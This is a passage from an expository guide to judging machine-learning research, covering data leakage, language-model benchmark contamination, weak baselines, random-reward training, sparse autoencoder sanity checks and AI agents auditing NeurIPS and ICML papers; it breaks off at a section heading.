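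Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found lower recall on a harder test. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. He did not measure false alarms either. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. The min-p paper's most damaging problem was also an omission, so reading the paper alone would not have revealed it. The critics found the missing ratings by opening the data, just as readers have to open the code to find where it differs from the paper.

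### Inconsistency and replication

None of these studies links internal inconsistency to failed replication. Bianchi and colleagues counted mistakes without repeating any experiments, and studies that plant errors measure only how well the checker finds them. Raff's 26 features did not include agreement between numbers. Gundersen's team recorded an error in the text of only one of its 22 papers, and that paper replicated. So a reader cannot get a likelihood ratio from this evidence.

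Inconsistent numbers may be a bad sign, because authors who copy numbers carelessly may also run experiments carelessly. But a paper that reports more numbers has more chances to contradict itself, and Raff succeeded more often in reproducing papers that had more tables per page. A simple count of mismatches could therefore penalise the papers that give readers the most to check. A better measure would divide the mismatches by the number of results reported, and count separately those that would change the main claim.

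## Whether test data were kept apart from training data

Information about the test data can leak into training and make a paper's reported score too high, even when all the paper's numbers agree with each other. Rerunning the code repeats the leak, and so does reimplementing the method from a description that includes the leak.

### How a leak raises a score

Suppose a model recognises 70% of new bird recordings, but 20 of the 100 test recordings are also in its training data. If it has memorised those 20, it gets all of them right, plus 70% of the other 80, which is 56. It scores 76%. In general,

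reported score = c + (1 − c) × true accuracy

where c is the share of test items that the model has memorised. The inflation is c × (1 − true accuracy), so the same leak adds six points to a true accuracy of 70% but only one point to 95%.

A leak can also make a new method look better than a baseline when the two are equally accurate. If both have a true accuracy of 70%, but the baseline is too simple to memorise anything, the new method will seem six points better.

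The birdsong group could make this mistake because it trains on five copies of each recording, with noise added. Lones warns researchers not to make such copies before splitting the data. If the group made the copies first and then put a random fifth of them in the test data, 99.8% of the test copies would have at least one other copy of the same recording in the training data.

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, added exact copies of 20% of the test items to the training data for eight datasets and measured the change in AUC. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The copies raised AUC by 0.015 on average. The gain was 0.0065 for logistic regression and 0.0255 for random forests, which combine many decision trees and memorise more easily. On five of the datasets, the models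 already scored above 0.95 without the copies, which left little room for inflation. On the two hardest datasets, the gains were 0.036 and 0.048.

### Eight types, 17 fields, 294 papers

The best-known survey of the problem is by Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. They looked at fields that use machine learning to reach scientific conclusions, such as medicine and political science, and sorted leakage into eight types:

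| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers test the model on its own training data |
| Preprocessing before the split | They duplicate rare cases, then split, so copies end up on both sides |
| Choosing variables before the split | They keep the variables that best predict the answer in the whole dataset |
| Duplicates | The same recording is in both parts under two file names |
| Illegitimate variables | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs |
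| Future data | A model trains on data from 2024 and predicts events in 2020 |
| Related records | Tissue data from one patient are in both parts |
| Unrepresentative test data | A study of autism leaves out the borderline cases |

The examples about blood pressure, tissue and autism come from published studies. Earlier researchers did not count the last type as leakage, since no information passes from the test data to the model. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also makes a model look better than it is.

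Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found 22 reviews, covering 17 fields, that had identified leakage in a total of 294 papers. Their preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), had put the total at 329. The preprint counted all 62 papers in a review of radiology, but the running list they keep at Princeton University now counts 16 of them. By May 2024 that list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, and almost a quarter of the papers came from one review of legal research.

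The list includes only reviews that found errors, so these totals are not a base rate. The share of papers affected also varies widely between reviews, from 18 of 122 in one on neuroimaging to 156 of 171 in the one on law. A leak does not prove that a paper's conclusion is wrong. Most of the reviews did not recalculate the results without leakage, although *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) describes the 294 papers as having results "invalidated" by it.

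### Civil war prediction

Kapoor and Narayanan did recalculate the results in one field, civil war prediction. Political scientists there had begun to use complex models such as random forests, and some reported that these far outperformed logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan's search found 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil war, used separate test data and had released all their code and data. They checked these 12 and found leakage in four.

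Two of the four papers incorrectly reused a dataset in which other researchers had already filled in missing values. The third filled in missing values in the training and test data together. The fourth used variables that were stand-ins for civil war.

These were exactly the four papers that claimed an advantage for complex models. If leakage had nothing to do with the claim, the chance of this match would be 1 in 495. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers, and in the fourth their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. This fits the memorisation example above, since a complex model can exploit a leak that a simple one mostly can't.

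The papers had appeared in leading journals, and none of the four errors was visible in their text. Kapoor and Narayanan found the errors because the authors had shared their code. As with the unspecified seeds in Gundersen's study, the same errors may have gone unnoticed in papers without released code.

### Which leaks matter most

Researchers have since measured how much different leaks raise scores. Roth compared leaky and clean versions of the same analysis on up to 2,047 public datasets, all of them tables of numbers or categories. The table shows the average gains from leakage in hundredths of AUC.

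| Leak | Roth | Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling or filling gaps before the split | 0.5 at most | about 0 |
| Reporting the best of several configurations on the test data | 4.0 | not tested |
| Reporting the best of ten seeds on the test data | 4.5 | not tested |
| Stopping training according to the test score | 0.8 | not tested |
| Choosing variables before the split | 1.8 with many variables per case, otherwise negligible | 1.9 with many noise variables added |
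| Splitting at random when the data change over time | 2.3 | not tested |

The rescaling step that Lones warns about breaks the rules but has little effect on average. In one of Roth's experiments, a series of such steps lowered the score by 0.7 points. Tuning on the test data matters much more, though Kapoor and Narayanan don't list it as a separate type of leakage. The effect of tuning shrinks as the dataset grows, and the gain Roth found from choosing among seeds disappeared at about 5,000 cases.

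Sharma shows how a leak can make a useless variable look informative. He assigned cases to random categories, then applied target encoding, a common technique that replaces each category with the average outcome of its members. When he calculated the averages before splitting the data, AUC rose by 5.9 points with about two cases per category, where a test case's own outcome counts for about half of the average, but by only 0.6 points with fifty.

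Sharma filled in missing values with a median, which had no such effect, but three of the civil war errors came from filling in missing values. More elaborate methods estimate missing values from the other variables, which may include the outcome. So a reader should ask whether a step used the outcome, as well as whether it came before the split.

### Several records of one person

Medical datasets often contain many records from each of a few people. To detect schizophrenia from brain waves, for example, researchers cut each person's recording into segments a few seconds long. If they divide the segments at random between the training and test sets, the same people appear in both, so the model can recognise the person instead of the illness.

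Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, screened 95 papers on this task and found leakage in about 65%, either from splitting by segment or from choosing variables before the split. The median accuracy was 97% in evaluations with leakage and 86% in those without.

In this field, an excellent result is a reason to suspect leakage. Three quarters of the leaky evaluations reported an accuracy of at least 91.3%, while only a quarter of the clean ones exceeded 92.2%. A score above about 92% was therefore almost three times as common with leakage as without, which is a rough likelihood ratio. Leaky evaluations also outnumbered clean ones by 74 to 25, so about nine in ten evaluations with such a score had a leak.

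The leaky papers could differ from the clean ones in other ways, so Racz and Csukly also ran the same methods with both kinds of split. With an ensemble of decision trees, splitting by segment gave accuracies of 94% to 97% on three public datasets. Splitting by person gave 82% on one and 65% on the other two, where guessing would get about 50%.

*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* tests the explanation more directly, on data about depression. The researchers trained a model to tell people apart, without giving it any diagnoses, and then looked up the diagnosis of whichever person the model named. This separated patients from healthy people perfectly (an AUC of 1). A model trained on diagnoses and tested on new people still reached an AUC of 0.96, so leakage had inflated a result that may well be partly real.

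### Maths questions that a model has seen before

Researchers who evaluate a language model usually can't describe the split between training and test data, because they did not make it. Developers train these models on huge collections of text, largely from the web, and seldom disclose what is in them. Many benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, are also on the web, so the training data may include them. Researchers call this kind of leakage contamination.

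In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for contamination without access to the training data. They suspected it because Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models had improved on maths tests even when trained with random rewards. They gave each model the first part of a question and checked whether it could supply the rest word for word. In one case they gave Qwen2.5-7B only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then solved it.

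The table shows the share of questions that two models completed exactly after seeing the first 60%:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

The last two tests came out after Qwen2.5. If Qwen were only good at predicting how maths questions end, it should have completed some of their questions too, so the difference is strong evidence that it was trained on many of the older questions. But age alone does not show that a test is contaminated. Qwen completed almost none of Minerva Math, which dates from 2022.

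Wu and colleagues also report that Qwen answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly from the first 60% of each question, against 2.4% for Llama. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because that version of Llama answered only 1.6% even with the whole question. The version trained to follow instructions, which is a better comparison, answered 43.6% from the whole question and 15.0% from the truncated one. A model can therefore sometimes answer a truncated question it hasn't seen before.

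A lower score on a newer test is weaker evidence than these completions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 18.3% on AIME 2024 and 6.9% on AIME 2025 over 16 attempts. But the instruction-following Llama's score also fell, from 5.4% to 0.4%, so the 2025 exam may have been harder for such models.

The completion test can also miss contamination. Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 questions, but Qwen3-14B, the version after further training, completed only 7.4%. The further training can't have removed the questions from the original data, so it probably made the model less likely to continue a text word for word.

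### How much contamination explains

Finding test questions in the training data does not show how much they raised the score. Developers have often concluded that the effect is small. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (OpenAI, 2020) compared GPT-3's score on each full benchmark with its score on the questions that did not overlap with the training data. For a quarter of the benchmarks, more than half of the questions might have been contaminated, yet most scores barely changed when the overlapping questions were left out. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reported mixed results. Contamination seemed to help a lot on PiQA and HellaSwag, but hardly at all on Natural Questions, where an estimated 52% of the items were contaminated.

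Models can also forget test questions they were trained on. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters on text that included benchmark questions. Even 144 exposures to a question stopped helping if enough other text followed. The amount needed was more than five times what the standard Chinchilla rule recommends for a model's size, but many modern models are trained on that much. Bordt and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 405B, a far larger model, had forgotten the data from the start of its training.

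A model is less likely to forget test questions that it sees late in training. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers gave a finished model extra training that included three copies of six whole benchmarks. Its average score was 53.3%, against 42.5% for the same model after extra training without them. Yet it solved only 40% of the AIME questions it had just seen three times. Extra training on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average further, to 61.2%. So contamination can inflate a score without explaining all of it, and the formula above may be wrong to assume that a model answers every copied question correctly.

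The developers' comparisons may also miss part of the effect, because they work only if the questions assumed to be clean are clean and if training on some questions does not help with the others. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, give reasons to doubt both assumptions. They searched the public training data of a model called Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a programming benchmark, and for 76% of the problems in another, CodeForces. No standard method of removing test questions caught more than 6.5% of these reworded duplicates.

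Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on half of the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so comparing them, as developers compare contaminated and clean questions, would have shown no effect. Accuracy on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points when reworded questions made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate they estimate for real training data. However, they created the reworded questions themselves and found no naturally occurring ones for MuSR, so the experiment doesn't show that Olmo's published MuSR score is inflated.

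Whether reworded duplicates count as cheating depends on what is being claimed about the model. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which any programming course might include. A model that learned this from ordinary code has learned something useful, and it may be fair to claim that it can do common programming tasks. But if it improves only on the benchmark, it isn't fair to claim that it can reason through unfamiliar problems. Spiesberger and colleagues found little improvement on related benchmarks, but some of these were poor comparisons, including one on which Olmo 3 scored close to chance.

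### What a reader can check

A paper's text should answer several questions:

- What did the researchers split? If each person supplied many segments or images, all of one person's records should be on the same side.
- When did they split? Choosing variables, making extra copies and averaging outcomes should all come afterwards.
- What are the dates? In forecasting, the test data should be later than the training data. For a language model, the questions should be newer than its training text.
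- How did they look for duplicates? A search for matching strings of words will miss most reworded questions.
- How often did they use the test data? The paper should describe separate validation data and say how many configurations the researchers tried.

The last question is hard to answer for a public benchmark, because the whole field has used the same test data. Roth cites a retest of ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark, for which Benjamin Recht and his colleagues collected new test images. Every model's accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. Roth takes this as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the scores. Recht and his colleagues instead attributed the drop to slightly harder images, since the models that did best on the old images also did best on the new ones. Scores on a public benchmark can therefore all be too high and still rank the models correctly.

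A new benchmark that one model never saw in training may still be seen by its successor. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy new benchmarks to code repositories and forums, from which they can enter the next model's training data.

Many papers do not answer these questions. A 2026 review, *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, found that studies using slices of brain scans seldom reported whether they split the data by person. A missing description is a reason for doubt, and papers that didn't describe their splits also tended to fail in the study of 22 highly cited papers. But a good description is only mildly reassuring. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rates 85 of 91 studies as having a low risk of leakage based on their descriptions alone, and acknowledges that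 it could have missed subtler leaks. The four civil war papers show how serious such leaks can be. Kapoor and Narayanan say their 21 questions for authors would have exposed all four errors, but a reader can't verify the answers without the code and data.

Looking at the files sometimes shows whether test data were kept apart from training data. *MalariaNet* describes a public set of 27,558 images of blood cells from about 200 patients. Researchers usually split it at random by cell, as the MalariaNet team did in the first version of its study. Every file name identifies the slide the cell came from, so comparing the names of the test and training files shows that the two sets share slides.

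One way to check a language model is to search its training data for the test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues did this for Olmo 3 and found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, word for word in one of the model's training sets. Olmo's developers had tried to remove test questions and had reported a ZebraLogic score. They have since corrected the mistake, which outsiders could find only because the data were public.

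## Whether the right controls and baselines were run

Other people can repeat a result exactly and still misunderstand what it means. In the birdsong example, the three-point gain could come from the extra training, and no number of repeats without a control would reveal that.

Repeating a comparison doesn't reveal the cause of a gain if a control is missing, and it doesn't expose a weak baseline, which exaggerates the gain. A group might spend weeks tuning its new method to reach 84% but leave the old one at its default settings, where it scores 81%. A few days of tuning might bring the old method to 83%, reducing the gain from three points to one.

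### Old baselines in metric learning

As with the LSTM in language modelling, weak baselines have made progress in metric learning look faster than it was. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that people can search for images like one they already have. The methods differ mainly in the loss, the formula that measures how wrong the network is during training. By the late 2010s, many papers reported that a new loss more than doubled the accuracy achieved with the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006.

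Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, traced some of the contrastive loss's low scores to a 2016 paper whose code apparently used only a tiny fraction of the image pairs available at each step. Most later researchers cited the low scores instead of running the old loss themselves. Some also gave their own method a better network. For example, a widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50 and compared its results with others' scores from GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 scored 48.7% on a set of bird photographs and GoogleNet scored 41.1%.

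Musgrave and colleagues gave 14 methods the same network and 50 rounds of automatic tuning each, then averaged ten runs. By one measure of accuracy, the contrastive loss came first on the bird photographs, with 68.1%, but the best newer loss beat it by 3.7 points on photographs of cars and by 3.1 on photographs of products. Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju (2019), in *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms*, had also found that several older methods do much better under equal conditions than people believed.

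A comparison can be unfair even when every method uses the same settings. FastAP, a loss function from 2019, came last on the bird photographs when each training step used 32 images, but it did about as well as the others with 256.

### Training with random rewards

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes several answers to each question and a program rewards the correct ones. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely. If the model's score rises, the obvious explanation is that rewarding correct answers caused the improvement.

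Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this explanation by removing that information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, with five kinds of reward:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
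| Nothing (each answer had an even chance) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Ordinary training, which rewards correct answers, gained only 7.7 points more than training with random rewards, so most of its gain did not depend on rewarding the right answers.

Shao and colleagues tested ten models and found that the effect varied greatly between model families. Incorrect and random rewards generally helped the Qwen2.5 models, although random rewards helped the smaller ones less. The same rewards nearly always left Llama and OLMo2 models unchanged or worse. They also tried two published training methods, one of which uses a single example. Both worked about as well as correct rewards on Qwen models but often gave no gain on the others. So if a new reward adds 20 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the researchers did not try random rewards, the gain is little evidence that the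 new reward matters.

Part of the gain came from a habit of the Qwen2.5-Math models, which often write Python code while solving a problem, even though they can't run it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% after training with random rewards. It was right in 60.9% of its answers with code and 28.0% of those without. (A table in the study gives 35.0% for the second figure. That would make the overall score 51.8% instead of 49.4%, and 35.0% happens to be the share of answers without code, so it is probably a copying mistake.)

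These figures alone don't show that code helps, because the model may use it on easier problems. So Shao and colleagues also made the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. In another experiment, they withheld rewards from any answer that contained Python. Format rewards then stopped helping, but rewards for wrong answers helped as much as before on MATH-500, so code doesn't fully explain the gains.

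It is less clear why random rewards push a model in any particular direction. Shao and colleagues point to a rule in the training algorithm, GRPO, that limits the proportion by which a token's probability can grow in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can gain ten percentage points, but a token with a probability of 1% can gain only 0.2. This could favour whatever the model already tends to do. When the researchers removed the limit, the score rose or fell depending on the seed. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler problem, where GRPO favoured whichever of two equally good actions was more likely at the start.

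In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that the limit's effect is too small to teach a model anything useful. They also found that random rewards improved Llama models. They suggest that random rewards do less harm to accurate models because these models write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this could be the full explanation. It took two versions of OLMo-2, saved at slightly different points in its original training, and trained both on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards, so chance rewarded the same wrong answers in both cases. The later version still gained more. With one set of answers, it gained an average of 4.5 points and the earlier version gained 0.6. With another set, the average gains were 13.7 and 2.9. So the result also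 depends on what the model has already learned.

Individual runs varied widely around these averages. In the group of 16 runs that gained 4.5 points on average, one run went from 13.5% to 80.0%.

Memorised test questions can't explain all of these gains, because Mao and colleagues used newly generated problems. Memorisation may still explain much of the effect in Qwen, since Wu and colleagues found that only correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on new arithmetic problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, although the model almost never wrote code. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares the explanations and describes the question as open. Even without an answer, the control shows that a rise in score alone doesn't prove that a model learned from correct rewards.

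The conclusion may not hold for the largest training runs. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, one of Shao's co-authors argues that leading companies use far more computing power than academic projects, and that their models may learn new behaviour from reinforcement learning.

### A starting score that was too low

The same study shows how much a gain can depend on the starting score. Shao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4% before training, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured it at 64.3% on the same benchmark. With the higher starting score, the gain from random rewards would be 6.5 points instead of 21.4, the gain from correct rewards would be 14.2 points, and format rewards would leave the model about a point worse than before training.

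This was one of the seven papers in which Chandak and colleagues checked the models' scores before training. They list several evaluation settings that can make a model look worse than it is, including the sampling temperature, the limit on answer length, and the lack of worked examples in the prompt. They concede that it isn't entirely fair to compare a trained model that saw no worked examples with an original model that did. But they argue that if training improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original with a better prompt, which requires no further training.

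Replacing only the starting score is also unfair to the trained model, because the two scores then come from different evaluations. A better prompt might have raised the trained model's score too. Finding out requires evaluating both models in the same way, which is only possible with the trained weights. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release these weights, along with the model's answer to each question.

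*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* gives an extreme example of how much the prompt matters. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.4 points higher with meaningless placeholder text in the prompt than with its default prompt, a gain almost as large as the one from training with random rewards. The paper also reports that its main results held with several different prompts.

A low starting score is less of a problem for Shao and colleagues' study than for some of the others. They argued that training mostly brings out abilities the model already has, and it fits that argument if a prompt can bring them out too. In a revised abstract from February 2026, they write that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without any genuine improvement in capability. But if researchers claim that their training taught a model to reason better, a low starting score could account for most of their evidence.

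### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders to make a model's internal activity readable. For each token, a layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers (2,304 of them in Gemma-2-2B), and a single number rarely corresponds to one idea. A sparse autoencoder approximates this list as a sum of a few features, chosen from a dictionary of tens of thousands:

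activity ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, which is also a list of 2,304 numbers. Each z is the feature's strength, which is zero for nearly all features at any one token. The autoencoder has an encoder that calculates the strengths and a decoder that stores the directions. Training adjusts both until the sum is close to the original activity. Researchers hope that each feature then corresponds to an idea the model uses, such as deadlines or kindness.

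They usually judge an autoencoder by four kinds of test:

- **Reconstruction** measures how much of the variation in the original activity the sum reproduces.
- **Interpretability** tests whether a feature has a clear meaning. One language model describes the feature from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to guess which of 100 texts activate it.
- **Probing** measures how well the best single feature predicts a property of the text, such as whether a review is positive.
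- **Causal editing** swaps features between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo". The language model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

High scores are evidence that training found meaningful features only if an autoencoder that had not learned them would score lower. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) with three partly random autoencoders. In one, they froze the directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they froze the encoder's weights instead. In the third, the directions could change during training but had to stay close to their random starting values.

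The best partly random version scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder. On probing the scores were 0.69 and 0.72, and on causal editing they were 0.73 and 0.72, so the partly random version came out slightly ahead. However, the best version was not the same one each time, as the averages for one autoencoder design show:

| Version | Reconstruction | Probing | Editing |
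|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single partly random version comes close to the method being evaluated on every test. Korznikov and colleagues tried five variants, counting different ways of choosing the random values, and reported the best one for each test. This gave the controls more chances than the method, which is the reverse of the usual problem with tuning.

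The editing scores also make the versions look closer than they are. Each score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same. An edit that did nothing would get about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, or 0.5 overall, so the version with frozen directions, at 0.55, is barely better than doing nothing. On a later layer of the same model, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the fully trained one, so the test could hardly distinguish them.

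The version that did best on editing is not really random either. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A direction can meet this requirement and still have a similarity of 0.6 with one that is useful for the task, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So this control reduces what the decoder can learn but does not remove it. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.95, the editing score fell to 0.68.

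One paper's claim that its random baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders is too strong. The fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the other 19 don't show that the baselines were equally good.

The study still shows that the tests are weak evidence of what an autoencoder has learned. If frozen random directions score 0.69 on probing, a score of 0.72 is little reason to think the trained directions are meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will track a property like sentiment by chance.

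Trained autoencoders may still find meaningful features that these tests cannot distinguish from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders rather than a judgment of autoencoders themselves.

Their other experiment tests the tool more directly. They created artificial activity from 3,200 known features and checked how many each autoencoder found. In the more realistic of two versions, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while the fourth recovered 43%. This is direct evidence that an autoencoder can reconstruct activity well and still learn the wrong features, though the artificial features occurred independently of each other, which real ones probably don't.

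### How defenders reply

In an earlier study, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the features scored about as well on interpretability as those from trained models. According to *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, interpretability researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks replied that the result was valid, but that the automatic scoring partly explained it. The study appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference under a new title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which is about the metrics rather than the autoencoders.

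Another reply is that autoencoders may find features of the text instead of features of the model. Even an untrained network passes on information about the words it receives, so an autoencoder can find a clear feature for the word "deadline" in its activations. Such a feature is real, but it isn't evidence of what the model learned in training.

Defenders could also say that features work in groups, so testing them one at a time is unfair. Korznikov and colleagues answer this with a probing test that uses the best five features together, where the trained versions led by only 3% to 8%. But the difference looks larger in error rates. Where the gap was largest, the trained version was wrong 10% of the time and the best partly random version 17%.

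Researchers have since looked for better tests. Chanin audited a standard set of measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) checked whether features whose directions closely matched a known concept became active when the concept was present. Up to 77% of them never did in a poorly working autoencoder, compared with 9% in a well-trained one, so this test can at least distinguish a bad autoencoder from a good one.

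### Two questions for any paper

None of these studies counted how often papers with and without proper controls replicate, so they don't give a likelihood ratio. A missing control or a weak baseline should hardly affect whether a rerun gets the same result, but it should matter more when someone tests the explanation, tunes the baseline properly or tries another model.

A reader can first ask what the score would be without the proposed cause. Ideally the paper includes this control, for example a run with random rewards. The reader should then check that the control removes the whole cause, and compare both scores with the scores from guessing or doing nothing. Without such a control, the reader can still believe the measurement but should doubt the explanation, especially if all the gains come from one model family.

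The reader can also ask whether the authors tuned the baseline as much as the new method. The paper should say how many settings they tried for each method, and whether both methods used the same network, prompt and limit on answer length. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, comparing the baseline's score with other published scores would have revealed a 15-point gap.

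## What happened when AI agents checked NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2026 papers

Most evidence linking a paper's features to whether its results replicate comes from small or old samples, because people had to repeat the experiments themselves. AI agents, which are language models that can open files and write and run programs, can check far more papers.

Three groups have used AI agents to check papers from NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2026. The share of papers that passed was 8%, 12% or 51%, depending on the group and the way of counting. Most of this spread comes from what the agents had to do and how much computing they could use, so none of these figures can serve as a base rate for the field.

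### Comparing papers with their code

An agent can check whether a paper's code supports its results without repeating the experiments. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built a system called AuditOwl to do this. They picked 100 empirical papers at random from the NeurIPS 2025 main track and found code for 87. Salunkhe and colleagues found code for the same share of their larger sample from that conference.

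An agent read each paper's code and compared it with the paper's claims. A separate pass then tried to refute the agent's findings. After that, 609 discrepancies remained, with a median of seven per paper, and 388 were of medium or high severity. The most common discrepancies were incomplete code and differences between what the paper describes and what the code does. The agent also found bugs and serious flaws in the methods.

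AuditOwl found the code behind every result it traced for only 8% of the papers. The other 92% are not necessarily wrong, since a paper fails this check if the script for a single figure is missing. Failing is weak evidence against a paper, as finding an error is, because so many papers fail. If half of all papers replicate, failing lowers a paper's chance of replicating to no less than 46%. Passing might be a much better sign, but comparing text with code can't show whether the papers that pass replicate more often.

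Eleven machine learning researchers judged 120 of the findings, from 30 papers. They called two incorrect (1.7%) and another ten trivial. The 95% interval for the share of incorrect findings runs from about 0.5% to 6%, but it should be a little wider because findings from the same paper are not independent. If the sample is typical, about ten of the 609 discrepancies are incorrect and about 50 are trivial.

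That is better than the 83% precision of the error checker that Bianchi and colleagues built. One reason may be that AuditOwl's findings cite specific places in the paper and the code, so a person can often tell whether a finding is right by looking at both. About half of the findings also come with a small program that tests them. For example, if the birdsong paper said that the group trained on 9,000 recordings, the program could count the files that the training script loads. But these figures measure only precision, not how many discrepancies AuditOwl missed.

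### A contest open to anyone

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing papers, organised a contest to test the claims in papers from the ICML 2026 conference. It ran from July 15 to August 2, 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026). Participants chose papers and gave them to coding agents. Each agent produced a public logbook of the commands it ran and the results it got.

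Hugging Face instructed the agents to check each paper's main claims one by one. If the authors had released no code, the agent still had to attempt a reimplementation. The agent had to run at least one substantial experiment on rented hardware whenever that was feasible. It could run a smaller version only if the full experiment was impossible or impractical, and it had to label that result "toy".

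A language model then judged each claim in each logbook. Under Hugging Face's rules, a full reproduction or a full falsification earned two points, a toy reproduction earned one, and an inconclusive attempt earned none. The organisers offered $4,000 in computing credits as prizes, including $500 for the best falsification or negative result, and said they would check the winners' results themselves.

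According to Abid, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. That is about 35% of the 6,352 papers that the conference accepted, a total given by 陈 (2026), in *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总*. The results for those 2,226 papers were:

- 51% had at least one verified claim.
- 12% (266 papers) reproduced in full.
- 23% had at least one claim that was falsified or contested.
- 11% (242 papers) got conflicting results from different teams.

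The two groups, 51% and 23%, cover at most 74% of the papers, so at least 26% had no claim in either group. Many claims remained inconclusive because files were missing or the agents had tested them only at a limited scale.

Abid's total of 35,908 claims is harder to interpret. It would mean 16 claims per paper, but the logbooks of the two leading participants average between five and six. The total may include a claim once for each team that tested it, or it may include claims from papers that nobody attempted.

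The contest found real errors. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function in the code that differed from the one in the theory, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler that programs add to make texts equally long. In another case, short experiments had missed counterexamples that appeared only late in a run. Some authors have confirmed the findings and begun to correct their papers.

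### Rerunning the papers chosen for talks

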